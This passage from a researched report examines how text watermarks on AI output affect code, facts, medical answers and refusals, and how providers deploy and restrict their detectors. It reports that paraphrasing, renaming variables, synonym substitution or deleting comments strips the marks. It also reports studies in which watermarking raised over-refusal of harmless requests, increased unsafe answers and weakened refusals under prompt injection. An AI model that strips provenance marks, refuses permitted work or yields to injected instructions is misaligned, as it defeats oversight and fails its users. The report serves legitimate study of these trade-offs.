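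The score has a weakness as a guide for providers because it gives equal weight to the whole range of pass rates, which ran from 39% down to 7.9% in the same HumanEval example. A watermark can therefore raise its score by being easy to detect at settings that break most of the code. The scores also look better than they are, because a detector that flagged every program in a balanced set would have an F1 of 0.67, and several rivals scored barely more than that.

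One of these was SynthID-Text, which scored between 0.67 and 0.81. Yu and colleagues ran it in its distorting mode with five competitors per match, so these scores don't apply to the version that preserves the probabilities.

SWaRL, a method by Javidnia and colleagues, trains the model itself to write code that a detector can recognise. The detector is a second network that trains alongside the model. During training, the model writes up to four programs for each prompt. Each program's reward is weighted 60% on the tests it passes and 40% on how confidently the detector identifies it as the model's work.

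On HumanEval, the marked model scored 3 points higher than the unmarked one on pass@1 and 9 points higher on pass@10. Javidnia and colleagues attribute this to the extra training on test results. To isolate the mark's effect on performance, they would have to compare the marked model with one that had the same training without the reward for being recognisable. The mark was also harder to detect on HumanEval than either green-list mark.

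MATRIX works on finished programs and doesn't touch the model. Nie and colleagues' software looks for places where it can change the code without changing what it does:

1. It finds loops and other constructions that it can write in two equivalent ways, and variables that it can rename.
2. It treats each place as a 0 or a 1, depending on which form the code uses.
3. It picks a pattern of 0s and 1s that satisfies a set of secret equations and rewrites the code to match.

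The detector reads the pattern from the program and checks the equations. Constructions and variable names carry the mark separately, so it can survive if someone changes only one of them.

The watermark did not change the pass rate of code from GPT-4 or StarCoder on HumanEval or MBPP. On APPS, a third set of problems, the pass rate of GPT-4's code fell from 68.01% to 67.87%. Nie and colleagues report an average detection accuracy of 99.2%, and their detector's success rate on marked programs was about 62 percentage points higher than SWEET's. After GPT-4o rewrote the marked programs, the detector still identified just over half of them.

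Pass rates don't capture everything this method changes. In one of Nie and colleagues' examples, the software renames the variables "n" and "factorial" to "N" and "Factorial_val". The program still works, but the new names break the usual Python conventions, and a colleague reviewing the code might object. The method also needs complete, valid Python with enough places where it can make changes. In a test with longer messages, the software marked only 361 of 760 programs.

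MATRIX also has the same privacy problem as any multi-bit watermark. Nie and colleagues designed it to carry a message that identifies an organisation and an individual contributor. A provider that used it by default could embed a customer number in every customer's code.

*PromptMark* (Fahad, Fuad and Sakib, 2026) adds the watermark through instructions in the prompt. A secret key selects some of the letters that programmers most often use to start names. The instructions are to begin variable names and comments with those letters, and the detector counts how often the model did so. After each attempt, the software runs the unit tests and the detector. If the code fails either check, the software sends the model instructions for fixing it and runs the model again. This took about two attempts on average.

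With Gemini 2.5 Flash on MBPP, 96.8% of marked programs passed, compared with 64.8% of unmarked ones, and the detection AUROC was 0.994. The watermark itself can't have improved Gemini's programming, but the marked version could retry using feedback from failed tests, and its prompt told the model to use the exact function name that the tests expected. A version without retries passed 98.3% of the time, so the prompt may explain much of the difference.

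The loss of quality is somewhat easier to estimate from the results for Claude Sonnet 4. Without a watermark, 96.3% of its HumanEval programs passed. With a simpler version of the instructions and no retries, 95.6% passed, about one problem fewer, and the AUROC was 0.773. The full method raised the AUROC to 0.930, but only 94.0% of programs passed, even with retries.

MATRIX and PromptMark could reduce the privacy problem for a company that wants to recognise its own AI-written code. If the engineer's employer added the instructions or transformations to its coding tools, it would hold the key and could check her code on its own computers. This wouldn't help with code she had generated on a private account. PromptMark's signal also weakens if someone renames the variables. After another model paraphrased the programs, the AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.71.

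### Larger models and whole projects

The researchers who proposed each of these methods also ran the comparison in which it did well, and they chose the settings for its rivals. Those settings can matter a lot. Zhang and colleagues used two competitors per match for SynthID-Text and found that it was detectable with little loss of quality, while Yu and colleagues used five and ranked it near the bottom.

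Most of the models were also small. The tests that changed how a model picks its tokens used open models with at most 70 billion parameters. MATRIX and PromptMark used commercial models, but neither changes how the model picks its tokens. So none of these experiments measured what a watermark like Google's or Anthropic's does to code from a leading commercial model.

Programming tools now work on whole projects, but there is much less evidence about watermarking at that scale. Javidnia and colleagues tested single functions and call watermarking at the level of a repository (a project's complete collection of files) "unexplored". Zhang and colleagues included repository-level tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, but used them to study whether detection survives deliberate disguise.

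Results for single functions could understate the damage to a large project. If a watermark caused an error in one function out of 200, it would break less than one HumanEval problem on average, which nobody would notice. But a change that needed 50 correct functions would succeed only 78% as often as before, because 0.995⁵⁰ is 0.78. A coding agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps, also writes file paths, commands and search strings that have to match exactly. However, an agent can run the tests and repair many of its mistakes, which a single attempt at a HumanEval problem doesn't allow.

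Detection should be easier in a large project. If 56% of tokens are green where chance predicts 50%, a function of 200 tokens has a z-score of 1.7, well below the threshold of 4. Ten such functions together have a z-score of 5.4. The engineer's manager might therefore detect a watermark in a whole module even if each function is too short to test. To do so with a private detector, he would have to send the provider the whole module.

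## Experiments on mathematics, facts and other exact answers

Medical summaries and answers to math word problems have to be exact, just as code does. A summary with a wrong dose is dangerous however well it reads. In *Downstream Trade-offs of a Family of Text Watermarks*, Ajith, Singh and Pruthi (2023) made an early attempt to measure the loss of quality across many tasks. They tested three kinds of green list on open models with about 7 billion parameters. The watermarks were strong enough for a detector to catch 75% of marked texts after 50 tokens, with 1% false positives.

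Watermarking reduced models' performance above guessing by an average of 10 to 20% when they had to pick from fixed labels such as "yes" and "no", about 7% on multiple-choice questions, and 10 to 15% on short answers. With fixed labels, the loss depended heavily on the key, because every prompt ended in the same token, such as the colon after "Answer". With a given key, the software therefore coloured "yes" and "no" the same way for every question. On one set of yes/no questions, about one key in five reduced a model to guessing.

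Later studies have compared green lists with distribution-preserving watermarks and checked individual facts.

### Word problems

Gu and colleagues tested green lists on a tenth of GSM8K, or about 130 school maths problems, with δ = 2 and half the vocabulary green. In the table, "balanced" lists use their method of pairing tokens by rank. "Caught" is the share of watermarked solutions that the detector flagged at a threshold set for 1% false positives.

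| Watermark | DeepSeekMath-7B, correct | DeepSeekMath-7B, caught | Llama-3-8B, correct | Llama-3-8B, caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3% | – | 38.6% | – |
| Green list | 21.7% | 41.7% | 37.1% | 63.6% |
| Green list, balanced | 25.8% | 90.9% | 34.1% | 89.4% |
| SWEET | 27.3% | 94.7% | 38.6% | 79.5% |
| SWEET, balanced | 25.0% | 94.7% | 34.1% | 100% |

The ordinary green list lowered DeepSeekMath's score by 5.6 percentage points and Llama's by 1.5. Balancing the lists recovered most of DeepSeekMath's loss but lowered Llama's score by another 3 points. With so few problems, each score has a standard error of about 4 points, so chance could explain any of these gaps. Gu and colleagues also report two different scores for the unmarked Llama model, 38.6% and 35.6%.

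Balancing the ordinary green list improved detection by far more than chance could explain. Even without balancing, the detector identified a larger share of these solutions than of the same team's watermarked programs, probably because a worked solution has ordinary sentences between the calculations.

The 3-point loss that Luan and colleagues measured with their blinded green list is firmer evidence. If they used all 1,319 test problems, the loss is about two standard errors, so it is probably real. The distribution-preserving watermarks in their comparison probably suffered from faulty software or settings, so neither study shows how a working one affects performance on mathematics.

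### Facts copied from a source

Many people use a language model to pull facts out of a document. Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies*, tested how watermarking affects this task with 1,000 questions, each accompanied by a Wikipedia passage that contained the answer. Equal shares of the questions asked for numbers, dates, names or codes, and descriptions. The model answered each question with and without a watermark.

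Ye and colleagues counted the answers that the watermark turned from right to wrong and subtracted those it turned from wrong to right. They adjusted each watermark until the detector caught the same share of marked texts, at a 1% false positive rate. The table gives the net loss of accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points. Results for two other open models were similar.

| Watermark | 50% caught | 90% caught | 98% caught |
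|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 2.1 | 12.9 | 22.3 |
| SWEET | 2.3 | 15.0 | 23.1 |
| DiPmark | 0.7 | 6.8 | 8.7 |
| Aaronson's rule | 0.6 | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| SynthID-Text, own version | 0.5 | 2.7 | 4.8 |

DiPmark is a distribution-preserving watermark related to the green list. At a 90% detection rate, DiPmark, Aaronson's rule and SynthID-Text each did between a fifth and a half as much damage as the green list. The green list did the most damage to numbers and dates.

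SWEET did no better than the ordinary green list. Ye and colleagues found that many names, dates and figures have an entropy above SWEET's threshold, so SWEET biases them too.

The losses from the distribution-preserving watermarks are harder to explain, because they should average zero across keys. Sampling error alone doesn't account for them. Ye and colleagues report that with one such watermark, 71 of 1,000 answers went from right to wrong and 35 from wrong to right, a net loss of 3.6 points. Those counts imply a 95% range of roughly 1.6 to 5.6 points. The published range of 3.1 to 3.9 looks too narrow for 1,000 questions, but both ranges exclude zero.

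The key is a more likely cause. A fixed key can happen to favour wrong tokens on a particular set of questions, and asking more questions of the same kind won't necessarily average this out. The adjustment for detection may also have contributed. Aaronson's rule has no bias to increase, so raising its detection rate from 50% to 98% must have required some other change, such as a higher temperature. For SynthID-Text, the change could have been to add competitors, which distorts the probabilities.

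Ye and colleagues also tried to reduce this loss. Their software finds the names, dates and numbers in the source passage and stops the watermark from affecting those tokens. At the same 90% detection rate, this cut the green list's loss from 12.9 points to 2.4. Most of the errors therefore occurred as the model wrote the fact itself. The rest, which became more common later in an answer, came from earlier changes in wording that drew the model's attention away from the relevant part of the passage. A second correction, which strengthens attention to that part, reduced the loss to 0.9 points.

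### Medical questions

*Marking the Wrong Symptoms* (Rieff, Staab and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test that separates the two modes of SynthID-Text. Six models answered 2,000 multiple-choice questions from US medical licensing exams at a temperature of 0.7. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | No watermark | SynthID-Text, 2 competitors | Aaronson's rule | DiPmark | Green list, δ = 2 | SynthID-Text, 4 competitors |
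|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 68.2 | 69.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 | 68.8 | 68.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.8 | 71.7 | 68.5 | 67.2 | 64.5 | 48.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.0 | 89.8 | 89.5 | 89.8 | 89.6 | 89.6 |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | 73.8 | 75.9 | 76.0 | 72.0 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| Phi-4 14B | 81.5 | 81.2 | 82.5 | 81.1 | 80.7 | 80.0 |
| UltraMedical 70B | 86.6 | 87.0 | 87.0 | 87.5 | 85.9 | 81.2 |

With two competitors, SynthID-Text did not measurably lower scores. The six models averaged 79.2% with it and 79.0% without a watermark, and each score has a standard error of 1 point or less. With four competitors, the average fell to 73.2%, mostly because of the small Llama model. That model also lost 4.3 points with Aaronson's rule and 5.6 with DiPmark, losses of three to four standard errors. Rieff and colleagues used a fixed key, so these losses may again be specific to the key.

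The harmless version of SynthID-Text was also harder to detect. The detector identified between 23% and 91% of the answers with two competitors, depending on the model, and between 71% and 100% with four.

A multiple-choice score may not reflect errors in the explanation that a doctor would read. Rieff and colleagues therefore used another model, Gemini 3 Flash, to look for invented terms, misused terms and faulty reasoning. A physician checked 650 answers and agreed well with Gemini about invented terms, but only moderately about misused ones. For this part, the researchers made each watermark strong enough, where its settings allowed, for 99% of watermarked answers to be detected. This meant running SynthID-Text in its distorting mode.

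At that strength, SynthID-Text raised the share of Phi-4's answers that were correct but flawed from 11.4% to 26.3%, while accuracy fell by only 3.2 points. Across the models and watermarks, marked answers included "Pentaprazole" for the stomach drug pantoprazole and "plutonium channels" for the potassium channels in cells. DiPmark did the least damage, but it has no stronger setting that preserves the probabilities, so its mark was also weaker. The detector caught only 60% of the Phi-4 answers marked with DiPmark. In a comparison across strengths, answers marked with SynthID-Text matched the quality of unmarked ones until detection reached about 90%.

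Rieff and colleagues found that marking only the final answer is a simple way to limit the loss of quality in models that reason at length before they answer. They tested this with green lists on four such models. At δ = 5, marking the reasoning as well made the output 36 to 69% longer, because the models kept rechecking points they had already settled. The accuracy of Qwen 3.5 27B fell from 94.6% to 77.1% when both the reasoning and the answer were marked, but only to 94.1% when the answer alone was marked.

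An earlier medical study is less reliable. Hastuti, Rajagede and colleagues (2025), in *Factuality Beyond Coherence*, had GPT-4o rate texts from a small medical model and concluded that watermarks often harm facts more than fluency. Averaged over their tasks and watermarks, however, the ratings fell about equally, by 11.1% for factual accuracy and 11.6% for coherence. The worst results came from EXP-edit, a watermark that should preserve the model's probabilities. Its text had a perplexity of 26.6, compared with 9.7 without a watermark, so the software was probably not sampling from the same distribution. Rieff and colleagues call the study's findings unreliable, partly because it had no paired answers without a watermark to compare when counting invented terms.

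### Truthfulness and refusals

A watermark can also change how a model behaves. In *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025) tested two watermarks, a green list and Aaronson's rule, at a temperature of 1. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, along with 3,819 harmful requests and 680 harmless ones that sound harmful, such as how to kill a Python process. Truthfulness fell with both watermarks on all four main models, and fell more with the green list.

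The effect of watermarking on refusals differed between models. Phi-3-Mini's refusals of harmless requests rose by 14.2 percentage points with the green list and by 43.5 with Aaronson's rule. Qwen2-7B's fell by 7.0 and 9.1 points respectively, but its unsafe answers rose by 1.2 and 3.9 points. Refusal rates hardly changed for Llama and Mistral, but they also gave more unsafe answers.

With 680 requests, sampling error is at most about 2 points, so it can't explain a rise of 43.5 points. The rise also can't be an average effect of Aaronson's rule, which leaves the chance of a refusal unchanged when averaged over keys. One possible explanation resembles Ajith and colleagues' yes/no problem. The first word or two often determine whether a model refuses. If every prompt ends with the same formatting tokens, a fixed key supplies the same random numbers for the first word of every answer, and some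 keys can push hundreds of answers towards "I can't". Testing this explanation would require repeating the experiment with many keys.

Verma and colleagues restored most of the lost truthfulness and safety by generating two to four watermarked answers and keeping the one that a reward model, trained on human preferences, scored highest. To get different answers from Aaronson's rule, they had to add randomness, and the altered rule no longer preserves the model's probabilities. In their two-token example, it lowers one token's probability from 90% to about 82%, a loss that would outweigh the benefit in text that must be exact.

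### Why fluent text can hide an error

Perplexity, the usual automatic measure of fluency, averages over all the tokens in a text. Suppose a 300-token discharge note has one wrong digit, and the scoring model gives that digit a probability of 5% and the right one 90%. The error raises the note's perplexity by only about 1% if the other tokens' probabilities stay the same. A different choice of adjectives could easily have a larger effect.

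The wrong text can even score better on perplexity, a measure of fluency. In one of Ye and colleagues' examples, the source names the case *Doe v. Smith*. The unmarked model gave the right name, and its answer had a perplexity of 4.17. With their version of SynthID-Text, the model wrote *Doe v. Smithson*, and the perplexity was lower (more fluent), at 3.31. The marked answer was also shorter, which may explain part of the difference, but perplexity does not show that the name is wrong.

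Rieff and colleagues found that perplexity rose steadily with the strength of a watermark but did not reliably show how much harm the watermark did. For example, Gemma's perplexity rose clearly under a green list that had no effect on its accuracy. When Verma and colleagues chose the watermarked answer with the lowest perplexity instead of using the reward model, they recovered none of the loss caused by the green list and little of the loss caused by Aaronson's rule.

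Similarly, a reader who rates an answer without the patient's chart can judge whether it is clear and plausible, but not whether the glucose reading was 78 or 73. The ratings that Google collected from Gemini users have the same limitation, unless the users checked the facts. Even a careful reader will see few errors if they are rare. If 1% of answers contain an error, a person who reads 50 answers has a 61% chance of seeing none.

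### Translation, summaries and structured output

Researchers usually score translations with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. Ajith and colleagues tested translation from English into French and German. BLEU fell by 5 to 10% with two of their green lists and by up to 15% with a third, whose green tokens depend on the meaning of the preceding text. A lower score doesn't always mean a worse translation, since a good synonym also reduces the overlap, but they also found occasional factual errors in the marked output. They didn't test a distribution-preserving watermark.

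Hastuti and colleagues compared both families on short summaries of patients' questions, using a similar measure of shared word pairs. The score fell from 0.046 to 0.025 with a green list and to 0.032 with SWEET, but stayed at 0.046 with DiPmark and was 0.049 with EXP-edit. All these scores are low, so they are weak evidence of whether a summary is right. The detector identified 57% of the green-list summaries and 82% of SWEET's, but only 9% of DiPmark's and under 2% of EXP-edit's. As with code, the watermarks that did not lower the score were rarely detected in short texts.

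The case against green lists for structured output rests on calculation. Gu and colleagues include JSON (a format that programs use to exchange labelled data), database queries and web pages among the low-entropy formats, but they tested none of them. Suppose a JSON record has 100 tokens and the model gives each correct token a probability of 99.9%. Without a watermark, the whole record is correct about 90% of the time. With δ = 2 and half the vocabulary green, that falls to about 79% if the alternatives are evenly split between the lists. A distribution-preserving watermark would leave it at 90% on average. A format checker would catch a missing bracket but not a wrong amount.

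None of these studies tested legal drafting, where "may" in place of "shall" can change an obligation and a wrong clause number can misdirect a reference. Nor did they test invoices, tax forms or dose calculations. Ye and colleagues used passages that touch on law, medicine and finance, but warn that their questions don't represent professional use in those fields. Rieff and colleagues asked only multiple-choice questions and didn't test report writing or long conversations. All the watermarked models were open and had at most 70 billion parameters.

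## What deployed watermarks have shown

Google tested SynthID-Text on people using Gemini for their own purposes, and Dathathri and colleagues published the results in 2024. Google sent a random fraction of requests to a watermarked version of Gemini and an equal number to an unwatermarked one. Users could rate each answer thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the team analysed about 20 million answers across both versions.

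The thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark, and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower. Both differences were well within the range of chance. The rates include only rated answers, since most people don't rate what they read. Google then turned the watermark on in Gemini. As far as Dathathri and colleagues knew, it was the first of its kind at that scale.

The random assignment makes this good evidence against a large loss of quality. Suppose 10% of rated answers contain code and users normally give 20% of answers a thumbs-down. If the watermark broke enough code to double the thumbs-down rate for those answers to 40%, the overall rate would rise to 22%, and Google would have noticed.

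A small loss of quality in code would be much harder to detect. If the thumbs-down rate for code rose from 20% to 21%, the overall rate would rise by only 0.1 percentage points. Even if users rated one answer in twenty, which is probably an overestimate, each version would have about 500,000 ratings. The margin of error on the difference between their overall rates would be about 0.16 points, so the test would probably not detect the loss.

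Users also rate answers too early to catch many errors in code. A programmer who pastes a function into a project and finds the fault the next day is unlikely to return to the answer and click thumbs-down. Each click concerns a single answer, so the ratings don't measure whether several answers to the same prompt became more alike. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that this loss of variety is a drawback of the setting they used.

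They also ran a smaller study in which raters compared marked and unmarked answers side by side. Gemma 7B, a small open model, answered 3,000 questions from ELI5, a collection of requests for simple explanations. The raters showed no significant preference on grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. If half the comparisons were ties, the other 1,500 would have a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, so the study could have missed a 52 to 48 preference for the unmarked answers. A model also has far more freedom when explaining something to a layperson than when writing a program.

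The tournament added little delay. Gemma took 15.527 milliseconds to write a token without the watermark and 15.615 with it, an increase of 0.57%. The percentage increase should be even smaller for large commercial models, because they need much more computation for each token while the tournament needs about the same amount.

### Claude and code

Anthropic has published less evidence about Claude. In its August 2026 announcement, it reports that internal tests showed no effect on the content, creativity or readability of Claude's text, but it gives no scores and doesn't describe the tests. It also cites Google's two studies. Readability doesn't show whether a program runs, and neither the announcement nor the support article on marking includes a benchmark for code.

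Anthropic argues from how the watermark works that its effect on code itself is negligible. After "2 + 2 =" there is one good continuation, so the watermark has nothing to change. Where a program needs an exact token, Anthropic says, "the watermark isn't applied", but it can mark arbitrary choices such as the wording of comments.

The example is right, but the published method doesn't fully support the general statement. SynthID-Text cannot identify which tokens have to be exact. It influences the choice of token whenever the model's candidates differ, including when the model splits its probability between right and wrong answers. If a loop has to end at n + 1 and the model gives n a probability of 10%, the tournament makes that error more likely under some seeds and less likely under others.

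So unless Anthropic's version adds a check, its watermark can affect whether a particular program contains this error, though it shouldn't make such errors more common on average. That is a good defence of the watermark, but it depends on settings that Anthropic hasn't disclosed, and it doesn't mean that the watermark leaves exact tokens alone.

Comments are a convenient place for a watermark because a model can phrase them freely without changing what the program does. For the same reason, a developer could safely delete them before sharing a file, which would remove much of the signal.

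According to Anthropic, the watermark covered all of Claude's current models worldwide by December 2026. It applies in the Claude apps, the programming tool Claude Code and the API that other companies build on, as well as to Claude models offered through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. Anthropic describes no opt-out for any of these, which is consistent with Barnes & Thornburg's advice that users can't turn the watermark off. Anthropic says it marks text everywhere because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit the watermark to one region.

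Six older models (Opus 3, 4.5 and 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and Haiku 4.5) are a partial exception. Their text may not carry the watermark reliably if a developer changes the temperature or either of two settings that cut off unlikely tokens. Developers often lower the temperature to make code more predictable, so the most exact output from these models may also be the least reliably marked. Changing these settings isn't an opt-out, because Anthropic doesn't promise that the watermark will be absent.

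*The Provenance Tax*, by Lasso Security, a company that sells protection for AI systems, suggests that agents need separate attention. It reports that SynthID-Text changed the correctness of tool calls in tests on six models. Tool calls are structured commands that a model sends to another program, for example to open a file or look up a customer. One wrong character can make them fail. The watermark also weakened the models' refusals under prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. On some models, the watermark changed behaviour more than changing the temperature did.

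Some change is expected, because two unmarked runs with different random numbers would also disagree on some tool calls. The weaker refusals are harder to dismiss, although an unlucky key may have caused them, as it may have in Verma and colleagues' tests. Lasso's results also depend on the settings it chose, and they don't measure Anthropic's version of the watermark in Claude.

Anthropic is well placed to collect data that could answer most of these questions. Claude Code often runs a project's tests after changing the code. If Anthropic switched the watermark off for a random share of coding sessions, it could compare how often the tests pass with and without it. This comparison would be far more sensitive than thumbs-up ratings pooled over every kind of request.

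### The dispute over words

Much of the public criticism of Claude's watermark was about prose. The technology writer John Gruber made the best-known objection in *Anthropic's 'Watermark' Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (Daring Fireball, 2026). Anthropic had described the mark as imperceptible and said it didn't change the meaning or quality of the text, so Gruber first guessed that it was made of invisible characters. He felt misled when he learned that the mark was in the choice of words.

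Gruber holds that no tool should "sacrifice an iota of clarity" to hide clues about a text's origin. Keyvan (2026), in *AI text watermarking and quality loss*, quotes the line and reports that it drew a lot of pushback, with many people debating how to define or measure quality at all.

Gruber's standard is strict, but a watermark that preserves the model's probabilities may still meet it. A user may get "grey" where an unmarked Claude would have written "overcast". Claude would have drawn "overcast" at random too, so the user loses something only if the keyed choice tends to be worse than the random one. The proofs rule that out on average, though not for every sentence or every key.

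404 Media, a technology news site, objects that Anthropic treats code as needing to be exact but treats different words in prose as "equally good". It also points out that the people who judged quality were data scientists or people who ask AI tools to write for them, not people who care about writing. The second point is a fair criticism of the Gemini test, because a poet or a contract lawyer might object to a word that most Gemini users would accept.

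The first point applies more to Anthropic's explanation than to the watermark. SynthID-Text uses only the model's probabilities, so it works the same way on code and prose and doesn't test whether two words are equally good.

In *Readers can't identify watermarked AI text*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke tested whether readers could spot the SynthID-Text watermark. He had an open Qwen model write three answers to each of ten questions, with one of the three watermarked. Readers had to pick the watermarked answer, and guessing would give an average score of 3.33 out of 10.

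In the first round, 278 people averaged 3.92 out of 10, and 51 of them scored exactly 6. The marked answer had come first in six of the ten questions, so anyone who always clicked the first option scored 6. Goedecke reshuffled the answers, and after about 4,700 responses the average was 3.44.

With that many responses, 3.44 is too far above 3.33 to be luck. Goedecke suggests that some people still clicked the first option every time, which would now score 4. The first-round figures support him, since about 37 more people scored 6 than guessing would predict, or 13% of the total. If 13% of the later visitors also clicked the first option every time, the average would be 3.42.

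The quiz is good evidence that readers can't recognise the watermark in ordinary answers. It is weaker evidence about quality, because everyone saw the same ten marked texts. Nobody had to check whether the answers were right either, and a wrong figure would look as natural as the right one.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, also defends Claude's watermark. He argues that it has no practical effect on the output and that Google had already been doing the same thing for more than two years. Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024) announced text watermarking for Google's products. The lack of a similar outcry over Gemini shows that any harm was not obvious to users. The watermark could still have caused harm, since a programmer who found a bug in code that Gemini wrote would have had no reason to suspect it.

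### OpenAI's delay and its new watermark

In August 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had had a text watermark and a detector ready for about a year but had not released them and was divided over whether to do so. According to The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught*, some people at the company thought releasing them was the responsible choice, while others feared it would hurt the business.

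The fear that watermarking would drive users away had some support. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Scraps ChatGPT Watermarking Plans* reports that almost 30% of surveyed ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it had a watermark. Yet the public supported a tool for detecting AI text by four to one, according to The Verge. People may well want to check others' writing but not have their own checked. Surveys also overstate how many users would leave, particularly now that the main alternatives, Gemini and Claude, have their own watermarks.

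OpenAI also worried about people who write in English as a second language. A watermark detector would correctly identify that ChatGPT had helped with their text, but a teacher or employer might treat legitimate help with grammar as cheating. The watermark would also be easier to detect in texts by people who need the most help with wording, because the model would choose more of their words. Style-based detectors pose a different problem because they may mistake these writers' unaided work for a machine's.

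OpenAI's public position changed in 2026, when European law began to require machine-readable marks. In August, Information Age reported that OpenAI had told ChatGPT users it planned to extend its marks to text, without saying how or when. On 5 October, OpenAI introduced a text watermark called textGrain. The Chinese journalist 樊 interviewed textGrain's lead author, Li Xiang, about how it works in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (2026).

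Li gives the example of a model that is equally likely to write "warm" or "cold". With half of the possible keys, "warm" has a 70% chance, and with the other half it has a 30% chance. Averaged over all keys, each word still has a 50% chance. The software here still makes a random draw after applying the key, whereas under Aaronson's rule the key would fully determine the word.

A provider can limit how much of this freedom the watermark uses. In Li's example, the key turns a 50/50 choice, which has 1 bit of entropy, into a 70/30 choice, which has 0.88 bits, so it uses about 12% of the entropy. OpenAI caps this share and calls the cap an entropy budget. The budget affects how much repeated answers vary. With the same key and the same preceding words, two draws in Li's example would agree 58% of the time, compared with about 97% for a thirty-round tournament. Programmers who generate several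 solutions should therefore lose less variety with textGrain than with such a tournament, if OpenAI's actual budget is similarly low.

OpenAI has also published more evidence on quality than Anthropic. Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) quotes a report by The Verge that OpenAI released benchmark scores showing similar performance with and without the watermark. 樊 reports that the tests used Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, and found no loss of practical importance on several established benchmarks. Unlike the academic experiments on code and facts, these tests used a leading commercial model. However, 樊 doesn't name the benchmarks, so the results may not cover code.

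Keeping more randomness may make the watermark harder to detect. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, calculated how much text a detector needs as the model gets more certain. They measure uncertainty by Δ (delta), the total probability of every token except the most likely one. For unedited text, and with textGrain's other settings fixed, the length needed grows as 1/Δ². With the best possible detector for Aaronson's rule, it grows as 1/Δ.

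If Δ falls from 10% in loose prose to 1% in a program, detection needs about a hundred times as much text with textGrain, but only about ten times as much with Aaronson's rule. Most detectors simply add up the tokens' scores, and these need about a hundred times as much text with either watermark. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee trace the weakness to the way textGrain divides up its random choices. They construct a simple watermark that retains just as much randomness and is still detectable in cases where textGrain is not.

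OpenAI's own comparisons look more favourable to textGrain. Rijo reports that it "matched or exceeded" the other watermarks the company tested, including SynthID-Text, but that OpenAI gave no figures. Both findings can be true, because Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee compared textGrain with Aaronson's rule in theory and didn't test SynthID-Text.

OpenAI's published detection rates were higher for open-ended text than for exact text. With a target false-positive rate of 1%, the detector caught about 95% of 400-token passages on psychology, but substantially fewer on mathematics. In another test with 400-token texts, replacing 10% of the words with synonyms reduced detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% reduced it to 17%. Li expects textGrain to catch mainly people who copy and paste a model's text unchanged.

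Most of OpenAI's users have more choice than Anthropic's, because OpenAI marks output by default only in the European Union and lets API developers opt in. Rijo quotes OpenAI as wanting "room to learn from real-world use and feedback". A programmer in Chicago gets marked code from Claude Code but not from Codex. A programmer in Paris gets marked code from both if OpenAI counts the output as eligible.

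It is less clear how far this plan had progressed by the EU's deadline of 2 December 2026. OpenAI had promised the European rollout within weeks of its October announcement, which would put it before the deadline. But on 6 November TIMEWELL (2026), a consultancy that follows the subject, could not confirm that the mark had reached individual users.

### Who can check a text

Claude's watermark detector was still in private preview in December 2026. Anthropic gives access to regulators, law enforcement, news organisations, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups. Selected companies can also use it, but only if they need to check their own Claude output to comply with the law. A manager would probably not qualify just because they suspect an engineer of using a chatbot.

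The engineer can't check her own report either, and a student can't check her own essay, even though her university may be eligible to use the detector. If the university's check comes back positive, the student can't repeat it. She would also have to persuade the university to run the detector on essays she wrote by hand years ago, which would be a simple way to look for false positives in her own style.

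OpenAI's detector is even more restricted. Only approved researchers and expert organisations can use it, and the company decides on applications case by case. According to Rijo, OpenAI keeps the tool off the public web because of missed watermarks and false positives. In 樊's interview, Li shares Aaronson's worry that people would use a detector to help them remove the watermark, and thinks wider access would need limits on who can use it and how often. A limit of a few checks a day might let a student test an essay without giving much help to someone trying to remove a watermark.

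Google has also opened its upload portal for SynthID only to a limited group.

The companies' assurances about privacy mostly don't cover the texts that people submit to detectors. OpenAI says its detector reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark, and doesn't identify the user or reveal any prompts or conversations. This limits what the person who submits a text can learn, but not what OpenAI can do with the text. Similarly, Anthropic says Claude's watermark doesn't identify users, but its announcement and support article don't explain how long Anthropic keeps submitted text or whether it may compare that text with its conversation logs.

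The privacy complaints about Claude have mostly been about surveillance of its users, as Han and Hashimoto describe. Goedecke rejects these complaints, arguing that watermarking doesn't violate users' privacy or make AI text more detectable in practice. He expects every provider to be watermarking text by 2027. If Anthropic's description is accurate, he is right that the mark alone can't identify anyone.

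A mark can still help someone who has other means of identifying the author. Suppose the police are trying to find out who wrote a leaked memo. Without a watermark, they would have to guess which chatbot company, if any, might have a record of it. If Claude's detector finds a mark, they know to send their warrant to Anthropic. Law enforcement is on the list of eligible users, so this requires no change to the watermark or to who can use the detector.

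## What the law requires and what it exempts

Anthropic's list of who may use its detector closely follows the list of expert users in the EU's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026). European regulators tried to limit the privacy risks of detection but accepted that watermarking might lower the quality of a model's output. The Code and the law behind it contain detailed rules on what a company may do with text submitted to its detector, but set no limit on the loss of quality.

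### The duty to mark text

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated or manipulated. Their methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as this is technically feasible, given the limits of each type of content, the cost and the state of the art.

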